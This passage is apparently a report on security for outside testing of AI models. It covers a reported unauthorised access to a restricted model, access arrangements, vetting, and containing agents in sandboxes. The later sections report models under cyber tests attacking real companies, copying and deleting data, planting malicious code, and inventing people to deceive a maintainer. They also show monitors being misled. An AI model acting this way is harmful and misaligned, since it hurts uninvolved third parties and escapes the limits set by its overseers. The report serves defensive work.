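In April 2026, a group of outsiders reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of the most closely restricted models in the industry, by combining a contractor's access with a guessed web address. The model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic decided not to make it generally available and offered it to a limited set of partners for defensive work. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, Anthropic announced this programme, Project Glasswing, on 7 April with 12 named launch partners, including itself, and around 40 other organisations.

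Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. The report relied on documents and one unnamed person. The group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that they could use the model but much weaker evidence of how they gained access.

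Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes Bloomberg's account of the method. The forum was a channel on the chat service Discord whose members look for information about unreleased models, partly with bots that search sites such as GitHub for details that companies have left in public. Bloomberg's source had permission to use Anthropic models and evaluation software through a company for which the person had done contract work. The group then guessed at the new model's online address, based on the format Anthropic had used for other models.

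That format reportedly came from a data breach at Mercor, a startup that works on AI training with several leading developers. Mercor's reported role is therefore limited to a clue about an address. Bloomberg withheld the name of the company behind the credentials, and nothing in its account shows that the company was Mercor. If the account is right, the group combined weaknesses at two or more organisations, none of which would have been enough alone. Even a seemingly trivial naming format can matter once someone has a login that works on the system it leads to.

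Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and confirmed the investigation to CBS News on 22 April. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reported that the company had so far detected no breach outside the vendor's environment and no compromise of its own systems. Anthropic's account does not fully confirm Bloomberg's story, because it leaves open who the vendor was, how many people used the model, and whether they reached it through the guessed address.

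The investigation was still under way at the end of that week's coverage. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relayed Bloomberg's report that the group still had access. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could reach many other unreleased Anthropic models, which would be more serious than the loss of one. The source said that the group had avoided cybersecurity prompts and built simple websites, partly to escape detection. That may be true, but the source had an obvious reason to make the group look harmless.

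It is also unclear whether the contractor's access should still have been open. The Next Web describes someone currently employed by a contractor. In the passage that Slashdot quotes, Bloomberg calls the person both a worker at a contractor and someone who has "performed contract work", which could include a finished job. Either someone failed to close the account after the job ended, or the account was legitimate but allowed too much access. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the worker gave colleagues access to the model, which doesn't match Bloomberg's description of an online forum.

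#### Was the vendor a testing contractor?

SiliconANGLE (2026) describes the person's employer as a contractor that evaluates Anthropic models. "Evaluating" can mean looking for dangerous capabilities, as METR or SecureBio do, or rating thousands of ordinary answers so the developer can train on the ratings. CBS News reported that Anthropic works with a small number of vendors to develop its models, which sounds more like the rating work.

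Some companies do both data work and safety testing. *Anthropic*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), lists safety evaluation and adversarial testing among the tasks that Anthropic gives to data-work platforms, along with choosing the better of several answers. So the vendor may have done safety testing, but no account of the case shows that it was testing Mythos Preview or that the model the group reached was a reduced-safeguard version. The case is good evidence about the risks of contractors' accounts in general, but poor evidence about specialist testing firms.

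#### Which controls would have helped

A hardware key would have made no difference if a legitimate user was willing to let the others in. Least privilege, which limits each account to the access it needs, would have mattered most. Bloomberg reported that a valid login and the right address were enough, so the server apparently did not check whether the account was entitled to use that model. A hard-to-guess address is a poor substitute for this check, because addresses appear in code, logs and other companies' files.

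Logging might have ended the episode sooner. A filter that looks for cyberattacks would not flag prompts for simple websites, but an alert for any account using a model outside its assignment would have gone off on the first day. Anthropic's statement refers to investigating "a report", which suggests, but does not prove, that the company learned of the access from journalists.

David Lindner, a security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen", reasoning that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access to Mythos. A long access list does increase the risk, but the reported route ran through a vendor rather than a partner, so shortening the partner list would not have closed it. The Next Web attributed the failure to a gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the vendor's controls. That explanation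 fits the reports better, but it depends on a method of access that Anthropic had not confirmed.

### Four ways to reach the model

Where the model runs and where the tester works determine how much an attacker can gain from a stolen account and how much the developer can learn about the test. These two considerations often conflict.

#### Remote queries

In this arrangement, the contractor works on its own computers, sends prompts to the developer's API, and controls its own questions and scoring. This is cheap and quick to set up, and it suits AL1 work well. But every answer ends up on the contractor's machines, where the developer can't control it.

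A developer can give a contractor deeper access by running the contractor's analysis next to the model and returning the result. But someone has to build the tools for this first, and each tool gives an attacker another way to extract information.

#### A workspace that the developer hosts

In this arrangement, the contractor logs into a computer that the developer runs, close to the model, and does its analysis there. The contractor can study files and results on the screen but cannot freely copy them out. Hurel and colleagues list such "no-export environments" among their controls against model theft. For the most sensitive documents, Charnock and colleagues suggest using on-site reading rooms and escorts, as other industries do.

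A thief who steals this login still has to get the material past the developer's controls. The drawback for the contractor is that the developer runs the computer and can usually see the work on it, including private test questions and unfavourable results the contractor hasn't yet checked. A promise from the developer not to look at this work helps only if someone can verify that the developer is keeping it.

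#### A secure enclave

A secure enclave is meant to remove that need for trust. It is protected hardware that can run a program without letting the machine's operator read the data or the model. In rough outline, the developer and the contractor would first agree on the test program. The hardware would then produce a signed statement of exactly which program it has loaded. Once both sides had checked the statement, the developer would release the encrypted weights and the contractor would release the encrypted test questions. The program would then run and release only the agreed output.

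An enclave that works as intended hides the weights from the contractor and the questions from the developer, which no other arrangement does. But the two sides must agree on the program in advance, and much good testing consists of noticing something odd and trying something new. Even an enclave that protects the weights can release a hazardous finding if the agreed output includes, for example, a recipe for a pathogen.

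Charnock and colleagues think that tools of this kind probably need to become more efficient for large computations, and easier to operate, before companies can rely on them at scale. They point out, for example, that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time. Enclaves also have a history of vulnerability to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing or power use. Hurel and colleagues include these attacks among the risks to the hardware that runs a model.

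#### Testers embedded at the developer

An embedded tester works inside the company, perhaps in its offices, and can talk to staff and read internal documents. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to accept evaluators on these terms. Little is public about how the arrangement will work, and CNBC reported that OpenAI's contracts with outside assessors were still unfinished in October.

Part of the demand for such access comes from questions that querying the model cannot answer. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, describes Anthropic's plan to work with METR on an independent review of test incidents in which Anthropic's models had reached real computer systems. A reviewer of past events needs records of who configured what, which further prompts to the model will not supply.

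Embedding has a clear security advantage because the material can stay on the developer's computers, under the same hardware keys, logs and limits that apply to employees. But an embedded tester may see far more than the model being tested, including plans for later ones, and will remember some of it when working for later clients. The developer also controls the tester's access to the building. If it withdrew that access for a genuine security reason on the same day that the tester found something embarrassing, outsiders would struggle to tell which was the real reason. A contract could address this by requiring the developer to give its reason in writing to someone outside the company.

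#### Why copies of the weights are a separate matter

None of the four arrangements requires the contractor to keep a copy of the weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, give a useful way of seeing why this matters. They define five security levels by the attackers that a system could probably stop:

1. amateurs
2. professionals making opportunistic attempts
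3. criminal syndicates and insiders
4. the standard operations of the most capable state hacking organisations
5. those organisations' top-priority operations

If a developer protects its weights at RAND's security level 4 but a contractor stores a copy at level 2, an attacker only has to defeat the level 2 defenses. Anthropic's 2025 measures aimed to protect weights against non-state attackers, which puts them closest to level 3. Even those measures required controls that a contractor with a dozen staff would find hard to reproduce, so it is easier for the contractor to test the model where the developer already keeps the weights.

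### Choosing controls for two engagements

Suppose a developer hires a contractor to find out whether a pre-release model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Three testers will have AL1 access for two weeks, including access to a helpful-only version. Two weeks is ten business days, half the minimum that Charnock and colleagues assume for AL1, although some testers have had only a week or less. The short window gives a thief less time to use a stolen key, but it also encourages testers to take shortcuts, such as sharing a login, to finish on time.

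The contractor needs only remote queries for this test. The main dangers are a stolen key, a forgotten account and a large collection of harmful answers, so the controls should concentrate on the account. The parties can base a request limit on the size of the test. If the contractor has 500 questions and asks each one 20 times because the answers vary, testing three versions of the model takes 500 × 20 × 3 = 30,000 requests. A limit of 40,000 leaves room for mistakes. Without a limit, a thief could query the model continuously until someone noticed.

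Suppose the developer wants two specialists to spend six weeks examining the model's internals at AL3, to see whether it hides some of its abilities during tests. They need to read its internal states, alter them and fine-tune the model. A workspace on the developer's computers is a better choice than an enclave, which would give the contractor more privacy, because the specialists cannot write their whole analysis in advance.

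| Control | Two-week AL1 test | Six-week AL3 review |
|---|---|---|
| Place of work | Contractor's computers, through the API | Developer-hosted workspace, with a reading room for the most sensitive documents |
| Accounts | One for each of three testers | One for each of two specialists, with separate permissions for reading and for editing |
| Login | Hardware key, then a token lasting a few hours | Hardware key at every session, from approved computers only |
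| What the account can reach | Three named versions of one model | One disposable copy of the model and a listed set of documents |
| Limit | 40,000 requests in total | 1 GB of exported files a day |
| Logs | Time, location, volume and version; no prompts or answers | Every file opened, edit made and export requested |
| Approval by two people | To add a version or raise the limit | To raise the export limit or open further documents |
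| End of access | Automatic on day 14; the developer then tries the old tokens to confirm that they fail | Automatic each Friday unless both sides renew it; the developer deletes the edited copy after the final report |

The export limit works because the file of model weights is large. If the model has a trillion learned numbers and each takes one byte, the file is 1,000 GB. A thief moving 1 GB a day for all 42 days of the review would get 42 GB, about 4% of the file. Anthropic limits outgoing data as one of its own protections for weights.

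The same limit also hinders legitimate research. If a model has 100 layers and produces 10,000 internal values in each layer for every token (the short piece of text that a model processes at one time), it produces a million values per token, or 2 MB at two bytes each. A passage of 1,000 tokens therefore generates 2 GB, twice the daily allowance. The specialists would have to do their analysis inside the workspace and take out only summaries and charts, so the developer must supply enough computing power and let them install their own software.

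Contractors should also be careful about loading private test questions into the workspace, because the developer could see them. They can use expendable questions for the internal work and keep the private set for a separate run through the API with zero data retention.

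## Vetting and clearing the people who test

A tester with a hardware key and access to only one model can still photograph the screen. The contractor that employs the tester, the developer that grants access, and sometimes a government therefore each decide separately whether to trust that person.

The contractor's part is an ordinary background check. The British government's version for its own staff and suppliers is the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS). According to the government's *National security vetting*, the BPSS covers identity, the right to work, employment history and unspent criminal convictions (those a person must still declare). The employer carries out the check, and it does not count as a clearance. A private contractor can copy these checks for everyone it hires, but it cannot search the records of the Security Service (MI5).

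The developer approves named individuals for one project and may turn someone down for a purely commercial reason, such as a recent job at a rival. Hurel and colleagues treat the screening of personnel as a joint duty of developer and contractor, though their table of controls does not specify which checks either should make. They also suggest that developers vary a tester's access by clearance or by the scope of the test. Scope is the more practical criterion, because a developer cannot grant a clearance and usually cannot look one up unless it does classified work itself.

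A security clearance is a government's decision, after checks, that a person may see classified information at a given level. The person must also have a reason to see the particular document, a requirement known as "need to know". A clearance doesn't directly affect access to a developer's trade secrets, which the developer can share with whomever it likes.

### What each clearance involves

People cannot apply for a security clearance on their own. In the UK, an employer must sponsor them for a role that requires clearance, according to the unofficial guide Careers in Defence, and the department responsible for the post sets the level. In the United States, a government agency or an approved contractor makes the request, and the applicant must normally be a citizen. The US Energy Department, which looks after nuclear weapons information, has two levels of its own, L and Q. It starts the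 process once an employer has selected someone for a post that needs access (Department of Energy, 2022).

| Level | Main checks | What it permits, given a need to know | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: BPSS (not a clearance) | Identity, right to work, employment, unspent convictions | Ordinary official information; supervised access to Secret material in exceptional cases | Depends on the employer |
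| UK: Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) | BPSS, a security questionnaire, spent convictions, Security Service records | Material of value to terrorists; unescorted entry to some sites | 2023 target: 85% within 25 days |
| UK: Security Check (SC) | As for CTC, plus credit history | Regular access to Secret; occasional supervised access to Top Secret | 2023 target: 85% within 25 days |
| UK: Developed Vetting (DV) | As for SC, plus a full review of finances and interviews with the applicant and referees | Regular access to Top Secret and to the most sensitive nuclear material | 2023 target: 85% within 95 days |
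| US: Secret | Questionnaire, fingerprints, criminal, credit and other records | Secret | 197 days on average for contractors' staff |
| US: Top Secret | As for Secret, plus interviews with the applicant and people who know them | Top Secret | 243 days on average for contractors' staff |
| US Energy Department: L | Similar to Secret, plus a drug test | Secret information outside the nuclear category; less sensitive nuclear weapons data | 96 days in early 2025 |
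| US Energy Department: Q | Similar to Top Secret, plus a drug test | Top Secret; Secret nuclear weapons data | 144 to 174 days in fiscal 2024 |

The British figures are targets because the government publishes little about actual waiting times. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) found that the vetting agency had at its worst completed 15% of CTC and SC cases and 7% of DV cases on time. In *United Kingdom Security Vetting* (2025), a written answer to Parliament, the minister Dan Jarvis said the agency was meeting all its targets. The same day, an MP asked what share of CTC and SC cases the agency had finished within 25 days in each of the past six months. Jarvis replied five days later without giving a figure. He also said the targets were regularly reviewed, so those from 2023 may have changed. In April 2026 he declined to disclose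 the longest wait for a small firm, citing national security.

Many American figures are available, but they measure different things. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, an official publication, gives investigation times of 60 days for cases that include Top Secret and 40 days for those that include Secret, counting only the fastest 90% of cases. The longer averages in the table come from ClearanceJobs, a trade publication reporting on a presentation by the vetting agency, and cover the whole process from the first paperwork to the final decision. Top Secret cases take an average of 20 days to start, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide.

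Even these averages may be unreliable. The job-board guide *DCSA Processing Times* reports that government auditors sampled 42 official timeliness statistics and found 36 inaccurate. The Energy Department times also come from the trade press, with the L figure from ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Shares FY25 Q2 Security Clearance Processing Metrics* (2025) and the Q range from an earlier ClearanceJobs article.

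A pre-release test may last only a few weeks, so a contractor that needs cleared people must have them before a developer requests the test. The quickest way to get them is to hire people who are already cleared. According to the Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, a person with a current Top Secret clearance and an investigation less than five years old can receive a Q clearance without a new investigation.

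### Why a firm cannot clear its own staff

The state owns the secrets and many of the records that investigators search. A contractor can request a clearance but not grant one, and it needs classified work to make the request. A new firm may struggle to win that work without cleared staff.

In the United States, a firm that does classified work must itself also hold a facility clearance, which is the government's decision that it is fit to do that work. An agency or an already approved contractor must sponsor the firm. Officials then examine who owns and controls it, clear its senior managers, and require it to appoint a security officer and run a programme for detecting insider threats. Once approved, the firm can request clearances for employees who need them.

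Ownership could be a problem for testing contractors, which often have clients and donors in several countries. The Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) records an industry representative's complaint, at a March 2026 meeting, about a form that asks firms about any agreements with foreign persons. She said that answering that one question took months of internal work.

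A firm with a facility clearance still needs separate approval for its rooms and computers before it can keep classified files in its office. Another industry representative at the meeting put the wait for facility accreditation at 12 to 18 months. Congress has authorised a pilot in which small contractors and universities do Secret and Top Secret work on a service provider's systems instead of building their own. That may be the only realistic way for a testing contractor with a dozen staff to do classified work.

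The UK also has facility clearances, but people at firms without one can still hold personal clearances. The government reviews these people's clearances sooner, after five years instead of ten for a Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) and after seven instead of ten for a Security Check (SC).

### When testing requires a clearance

Most testing for private developers requires no security clearance, because the model is a company secret rather than a government one, and contractors can write questions about viruses or software flaws from published science. Contractors need a clearance when a government gives them classified information, such as intelligence on what a particular terrorist group is trying to build. Test questions based on that intelligence would normally be classified too, and the answers might be as well.

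American law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists, and the government has long maintained that this applies even if a private person worked it out. Secret Restricted Data requires a Q clearance, although other Secret information requires only a Secret or L clearance. A contractor that assembled a detailed nuclear test from open sources could therefore end up holding material its own staff may not lawfully see. According to its 2025 safety report for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic avoided this problem by leaving nuclear testing to the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, which gave the company only high-level results and guidance.

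Job notices are good evidence of what governments require for other weapons work. According to *Expression of Interest- Chem Bio*, the UK AI Security Institute requires recruits to its chemistry and biology team to obtain Developed Vetting (DV) clearance, and sponsors those who have no clearance. The team expects to work more closely with the security services and AI developers, according to another of the institute's notices, with a July 2026 deadline, and this is a likely reason for the requirement.

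These notices are for the institute's employees. An outside firm working for it would need at least BPSS checks for anyone with access to government assets, and further checks if the responsible department asked for them. Independent research bodies sometimes face similar demands. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, required SC eligibility and a separate check linked to the government's defence laboratory for one research post.

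In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Hurel and colleagues report that the government refocused CAISI on national security in 2025, including on hidden vulnerabilities in adversaries' AI systems. A contractor helping with that work would need staff with security clearances to read intelligence reports, but presumably not to run public test questions on a Chinese model that anyone can download.

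### Experts, graders, volunteers and suppliers

The people best able to judge a model's answers about weapons have often spent their careers in government laboratories. When they leave, they lose access to classified information but must still keep what they know secret. Suppose a retired nuclear scientist grades answers part-time at home and marks one "correct". If that answer is classified, the mark has confirmed it. Letting the scientist skip questions doesn't solve the problem, because the pattern of skipped questions is also a clue. The contractor should ask about past clearances before sending anything, and keep the person away from the whole subject if there is any doubt.

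Graders in biology or chemistry pose a simpler problem because they need answers to read and rarely need access to the model. A contractor can remove the names of the model and the developer, and divide a long protocol among several graders so that none of them sees all of it. But a protocol can fail because two individually correct steps don't fit together, so someone has to read all of it. That person should be vetted the most carefully.

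Some trials compare novices who have access to a model with novices who do not, to measure whether the model helps. Heavy vetting would spoil such a trial, because volunteers who have passed months of government checks are unlikely to resemble the amateurs the trial is meant to represent, and few people would wait that long to take part. An identity check and a signed agreement are reasonable, but the main protection has to come from the task. Researchers can have volunteers grow a harmless organism in a supervised laboratory, using techniques similar to those a dangerous one would require, and can close the volunteers' accounts when they leave.

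Subcontractors get less day-to-day supervision than employees, so the British guidance allows shorter clearances for them. A testing contractor could similarly approve a freelance specialist for one project and check them again before the next. It also needs to consider suppliers who do no testing, because the technician who maintains the server may be able to read every transcript on it, which most testers cannot.

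### What insider cases show about vetting

GAO (2026), the US Congress's auditor, lists insiders among the threats to defence contractors, alongside cyberattacks and espionage. It is harder to establish whether vetting stops many of them. The head of the Pentagon office that reviews contractors' clearance cases told the March 2026 meeting that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favourably. The prospect of a check may deter unsuitable people from applying, but nobody can count how many.

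Jack Teixeira, an American air guardsman, had passed the checks for a Top Secret clearance before he began posting classified documents to an online chat group in 2022. His job maintaining computer systems gave him access to intelligence he had no reason to read. An Air Force investigation found that colleagues had noticed him looking at such material and that some deliberately failed to report all they knew. Vetting had assessed him at one point in time, and the people who saw his later behaviour did too little about it.

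Some vetting failures begin with the background check. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an army biodefence scientist, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before any trial, and some scientists dispute the FBI's conclusion. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts that reviewed his records reported in 2011 that his psychiatric history would have barred him from a Secret clearance if officials had known about it. The case supports more thorough vetting, but it also shows how much a check depends on the information investigators receive.

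Governments have tried to replace one-time clearance decisions with continuing checks. The United States now monitors cleared people continuously through automated searches of criminal and other records, but staff struggle to keep up with the alerts. According to the Performance Accountability Council, the backlog of cases needing follow-up rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026. In Britain, Brian Sims reported after the 2023 audit that the vetting agency had missed its target for follow-up checks on DV holders since the start of 2018. Neither system would detect a tester who had grown careless or resentful but had no new debts or arrests.

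Carelessness is probably the more common problem. K4i's *815 Security Violations, 1,032 Open Vulnerabilities*, a secondary account of official US data, attributes 58.9% of the 815 violations at cleared contractors in fiscal 2025 to classified information turning up on unclassified systems. That is about 480 cases, at firms whose staff had been vetted. Vetting would also have done little to stop the contract worker who reportedly let outsiders reach Claude Mythos Preview, since that person already had permission to use Anthropic's models.

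Clearance also narrows the field of possible testers. One copy of a notice for the AI Security Institute's biology work, *Research Scientist/Engineer, Biological and Chemical Models*, restricts the post to UK nationals. In another copy, the Institute says it often welcomes applicants of any nationality but cannot do so for this role. A further notice from the Institute says DV usually requires around ten years' residence. A British virologist who had spent the past decade at an American university might not meet that requirement. If private developers required clearance for ordinary testing, they would lose many capable people to checks designed to protect somebody else's secrets. Even without a clearance requirement, export rules can restrict foreign nationals' access to some technical material.

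The usual reply is that vetting was meant to work alongside other controls. Reality Winner, who worked for a contractor at the US National Security Agency and had a Top Secret clearance, leaked a classified report to a news website in 2017. According to the FBI, the agency's logs showed that six people had printed the report, and a search of their work computers found that only Winner had emailed the website. Vetting had failed to exclude her, but the logs made it possible to identify her within days because so few people had printed the report, though by then she had already leaked it.

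Monitoring can miss theft by employees. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. Prosecutors said that he began uploading files to a personal account in 2022, after pasting their contents into a notes program, and that Google first caught him uploading files in December 2023. Logs of file transfers are of limited use if an employee can copy confidential material into a note that looks harmless.

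Need-to-know limits are the cheapest of these protections for a small contractor, and they make the others easier. If only 4 of its 20 staff can open the most dangerous transcripts, it can check those four thoroughly, read their access logs every week and ask them directly when something looks odd. New recruits can work on harmless material while they are being vetted. American agencies have a similar practice. By the Performance Accountability Council's incomplete count, about 80% of people undergoing vetting can start work on a preliminary decision while the full investigation continues. The contractor should decide who needs the thorough checks by what they can open, not by job title, so the server technician belongs on the list unless encryption keeps the files unreadable to them.

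## Keeping the tested model inside the test environment

Vetting and account limits protect a contractor's material from people who might take or misuse it. A contractor that tests AI agents, which are models that use tools and work through long tasks by themselves, must also protect outsiders from the model. In 2026, with no thief or dishonest employee involved, models under test broke into real companies' systems from an environment run by the contractor Irregular, and others tried to deceive members of the public during a test at a British government institute.

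This duty has grown because testers now do more than ask a model questions about hacking, which gives it no access to anyone's computer. To find out whether the model can carry out an attack, they give it a computer, a network of simulated victims and many hours to work, all inside a barrier called a sandbox. If the sandbox has a gap, the tester has connected an automated attacker, often with its usual filters off, to computers outside the test.

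### An open connection at Irregular

Irregular's tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the tester hides secret text on a simulated network and tells the model to break in and retrieve it. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines could reach the internet.

Anthropic discovered this after a test inside OpenAI led to a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It searched 141,006 of its own past runs for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the result: six runs, in three incidents, had reached the real systems of three organisations. In September, an assessment of the models' conduct by Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident, which the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.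 The four incidents involved different models:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems in January 2026, after failing to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It did so in four separate runs, reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's live data, copied user data and deleted records.
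- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library of code. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and through one of them the model got into a security company's infrastructure.
- An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Other developers' models had taken the same tests. In *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had attacked a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's name. According to Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Meta and Google also had cases, and Irregular regards all four developers' cases as one issue.

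Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces that issue to a single test scenario. This fits the attacks on the company with the shared name but not everything Anthropic found, because Anthropic's first three incidents each came from a different scenario. All three involved the open connection. Withdrawing one scenario would therefore not have been enough, and Irregular acknowledges that most of the problems came from its internet controls.

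These models had an open connection and did not have to defeat a barrier. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction clarifying that they did not "escape". OpenAI's models did escape in the Hugging Face case, by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. A contractor has to guard against both open connections and unknown flaws, but open connections are much easier to find and close.

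### Deliberate internet access at the AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is not a contractor, but it does similar work with similar access. In July 2026 it ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

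In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because somebody was alert.

In this case, AISI intentionally gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the simulated networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. It did not cover what they could do on the open internet. AISI had not thought such instructions necessary for models that their developers had trained to behave well. Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) quotes AISI's acknowledgement, in its technical report,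 that clearer instructions might have prevented the behaviour.

AISI made two other mistakes. In some runs, a faulty prompt gave the agent the false impression that it could not solve the task within the rules, though agents also broke the rules in runs without this fault. Nobody was watching the runs live, either. The activity went on for up to three days before AISI's general security monitoring detected odd traffic.

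The open connection also let separate runs affect each other. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and GPT-5.6 Sol picked up a login token that another developer's agent had left exposed. This harms the measurements as well as security, because a run that benefits from an earlier run's work is not an independent test.

It is hard to know how many other testers have had such failures without noticing. METR (2026), the contractor that measures autonomy, reported at the end of August that an initial scan of its tests found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. That is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic's first scan missed an incident.

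### What a contractor should do before and during a run

In October 2026, three American agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* summarises them. The duties below follow from the faults at Irregular and AISI and partly overlap with that guidance.

#### Agree the scope in writing

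The contractor and developer should list the systems that the model may attack and the outside services that it may use for other purposes, and prohibit everything else. Some actions, such as opening an account with an outside company, could require a person's approval each time. In *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026), Kok Tin Gan, who runs the security firm NyxLab, similarly says that managing agents increasingly means deciding what authority they have and which actions need approval.

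At Irregular, the instructions gave the target's name and its address inside the simulated network. None of Anthropic's four prompts set any limit on where else the model could look. Written limits might have changed Opus 4.7's behaviour in particular. In its reasoning, that model identified the company as real but treated it as a legitimate target because it was reachable and had the right name. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. Clear rules for using the internet might also have prevented some of the actions at AISI.

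The agreement should also count any action on an outside system as a containment failure, whatever the model's instructions were. The American agencies' definition covers significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise an operator's explicit or implicit controls, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Under that definition, the two sides could dispute whether a model told to attack a company by name had been instructed to attack the real company.

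#### Check every network path

Before a run, someone should try to reach the outside world from each machine the model can use, by every available route, and repeat the check whenever the configuration changes. This check would have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents at Irregular. Anthropic believes none of them would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. At AISI, the check would only have confirmed what the staff already knew.

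A trial run of the model is a poor substitute for checking the network directly. A direct check can find an open connection at the first attempt, because the connection is open whether or not the model uses it. Irregular puts the rate of incidents below 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000 and the runs were independent, a trial of 100 runs would have about a 1% chance (1 − 0.9999^100) of revealing the problem, and a full test of 10,000 runs would then have a 63% chance of causing at least one incident.

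The contractor should also keep a record of each configuration. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that a customer should be able to learn, months later, whether its runs used a faulty set-up. The commentary notes that even a well-written scope depends on the environment working as both sides think it does.

#### Choose names that belong to nobody

Irregular says it normally checks whether a fictional name belongs to a real company or website, but missed this one because the domain was not widely known. Somebody could also register a name after the check, so Irregular now recommends repeating the check before every run.

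A more reliable method is to use the internet addresses that standards bodies have set aside for testing and examples, such as those ending in ".test", which nobody can register. The contractor could also buy the matching domain itself. Either step would probably have prevented the Opus 4.7 attacks and the similar OpenAI case. Neither would have affected the malicious package, the scan of 9,000 targets or the events at AISI.

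#### Tell the model the truth about its surroundings

A model that has been told it has no internet access has a reason to treat a real company's server as part of the exercise. In July, Anthropic thought an accurate prompt might have changed its models' behaviour, and it described the incidents as mainly operational failures. By September it had partly changed its mind, and it now thinks its models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real.

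Mythos 5 is the hardest case. Anthropic replayed its run from several points, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the environment was real. The model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. AISI tried something similar with its own incident. Telling the model that its target was a real, uninvolved person did not reduce the rate of attacks, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's replays of the AISI case, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

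These replays start partway through a run, when the model has already spent hours on one approach, so a truthful prompt at the beginning might have more effect. A truthful prompt is worth giving in any case, because a false one makes it hard for investigators to tell whether a model was misled or reckless. But a contractor can't rely on it to keep a model like Mythos 5 away from real targets.

#### Watch the run as it happens

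The Claude runs at Irregular lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, which left plenty of time for someone to step in. Irregular says it missed them because hacking is expected in the logs of a hacking test, so ordinary security tools also raise alarms about legitimate actions. This makes it hard to monitor what the model is doing, but it is much less of a problem when monitoring where the traffic is going, since any connection outside the agreed list is suspicious whatever it contains.

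Monitors that read a model's reasoning can also be misled by it. When Anthropic tested new ones on the old transcripts, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model had reasoned that nothing was real. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action, caught such behaviour reliably. Blocking matters because the malicious package did its damage in about an hour, and a person reading an alert might not have acted in time. Live monitoring would have helped in all of these incidents, and AISI has made it one of its main changes.

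#### Decide in advance what ends a run

A run should stop automatically the first time the model contacts a system outside the scope. It should also stop automatically if a monitor fails, because nobody knows what the model is doing while the monitor is down. The American agencies recommend shutdown policies for both situations, and want operators to confirm that the monitors and network limits work before restarting an agent.

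The model should also have a way to abort its task. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort, so a working exit might have prevented that incident. A contractor still shouldn't count on the model to use the exit. The research model stopped by itself, but when Anthropic replayed the run, the model usually continued its attack. AISI responded well, stopping everything within about an hour of its alert, but the alert came far too late.

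### Who was responsible at Irregular

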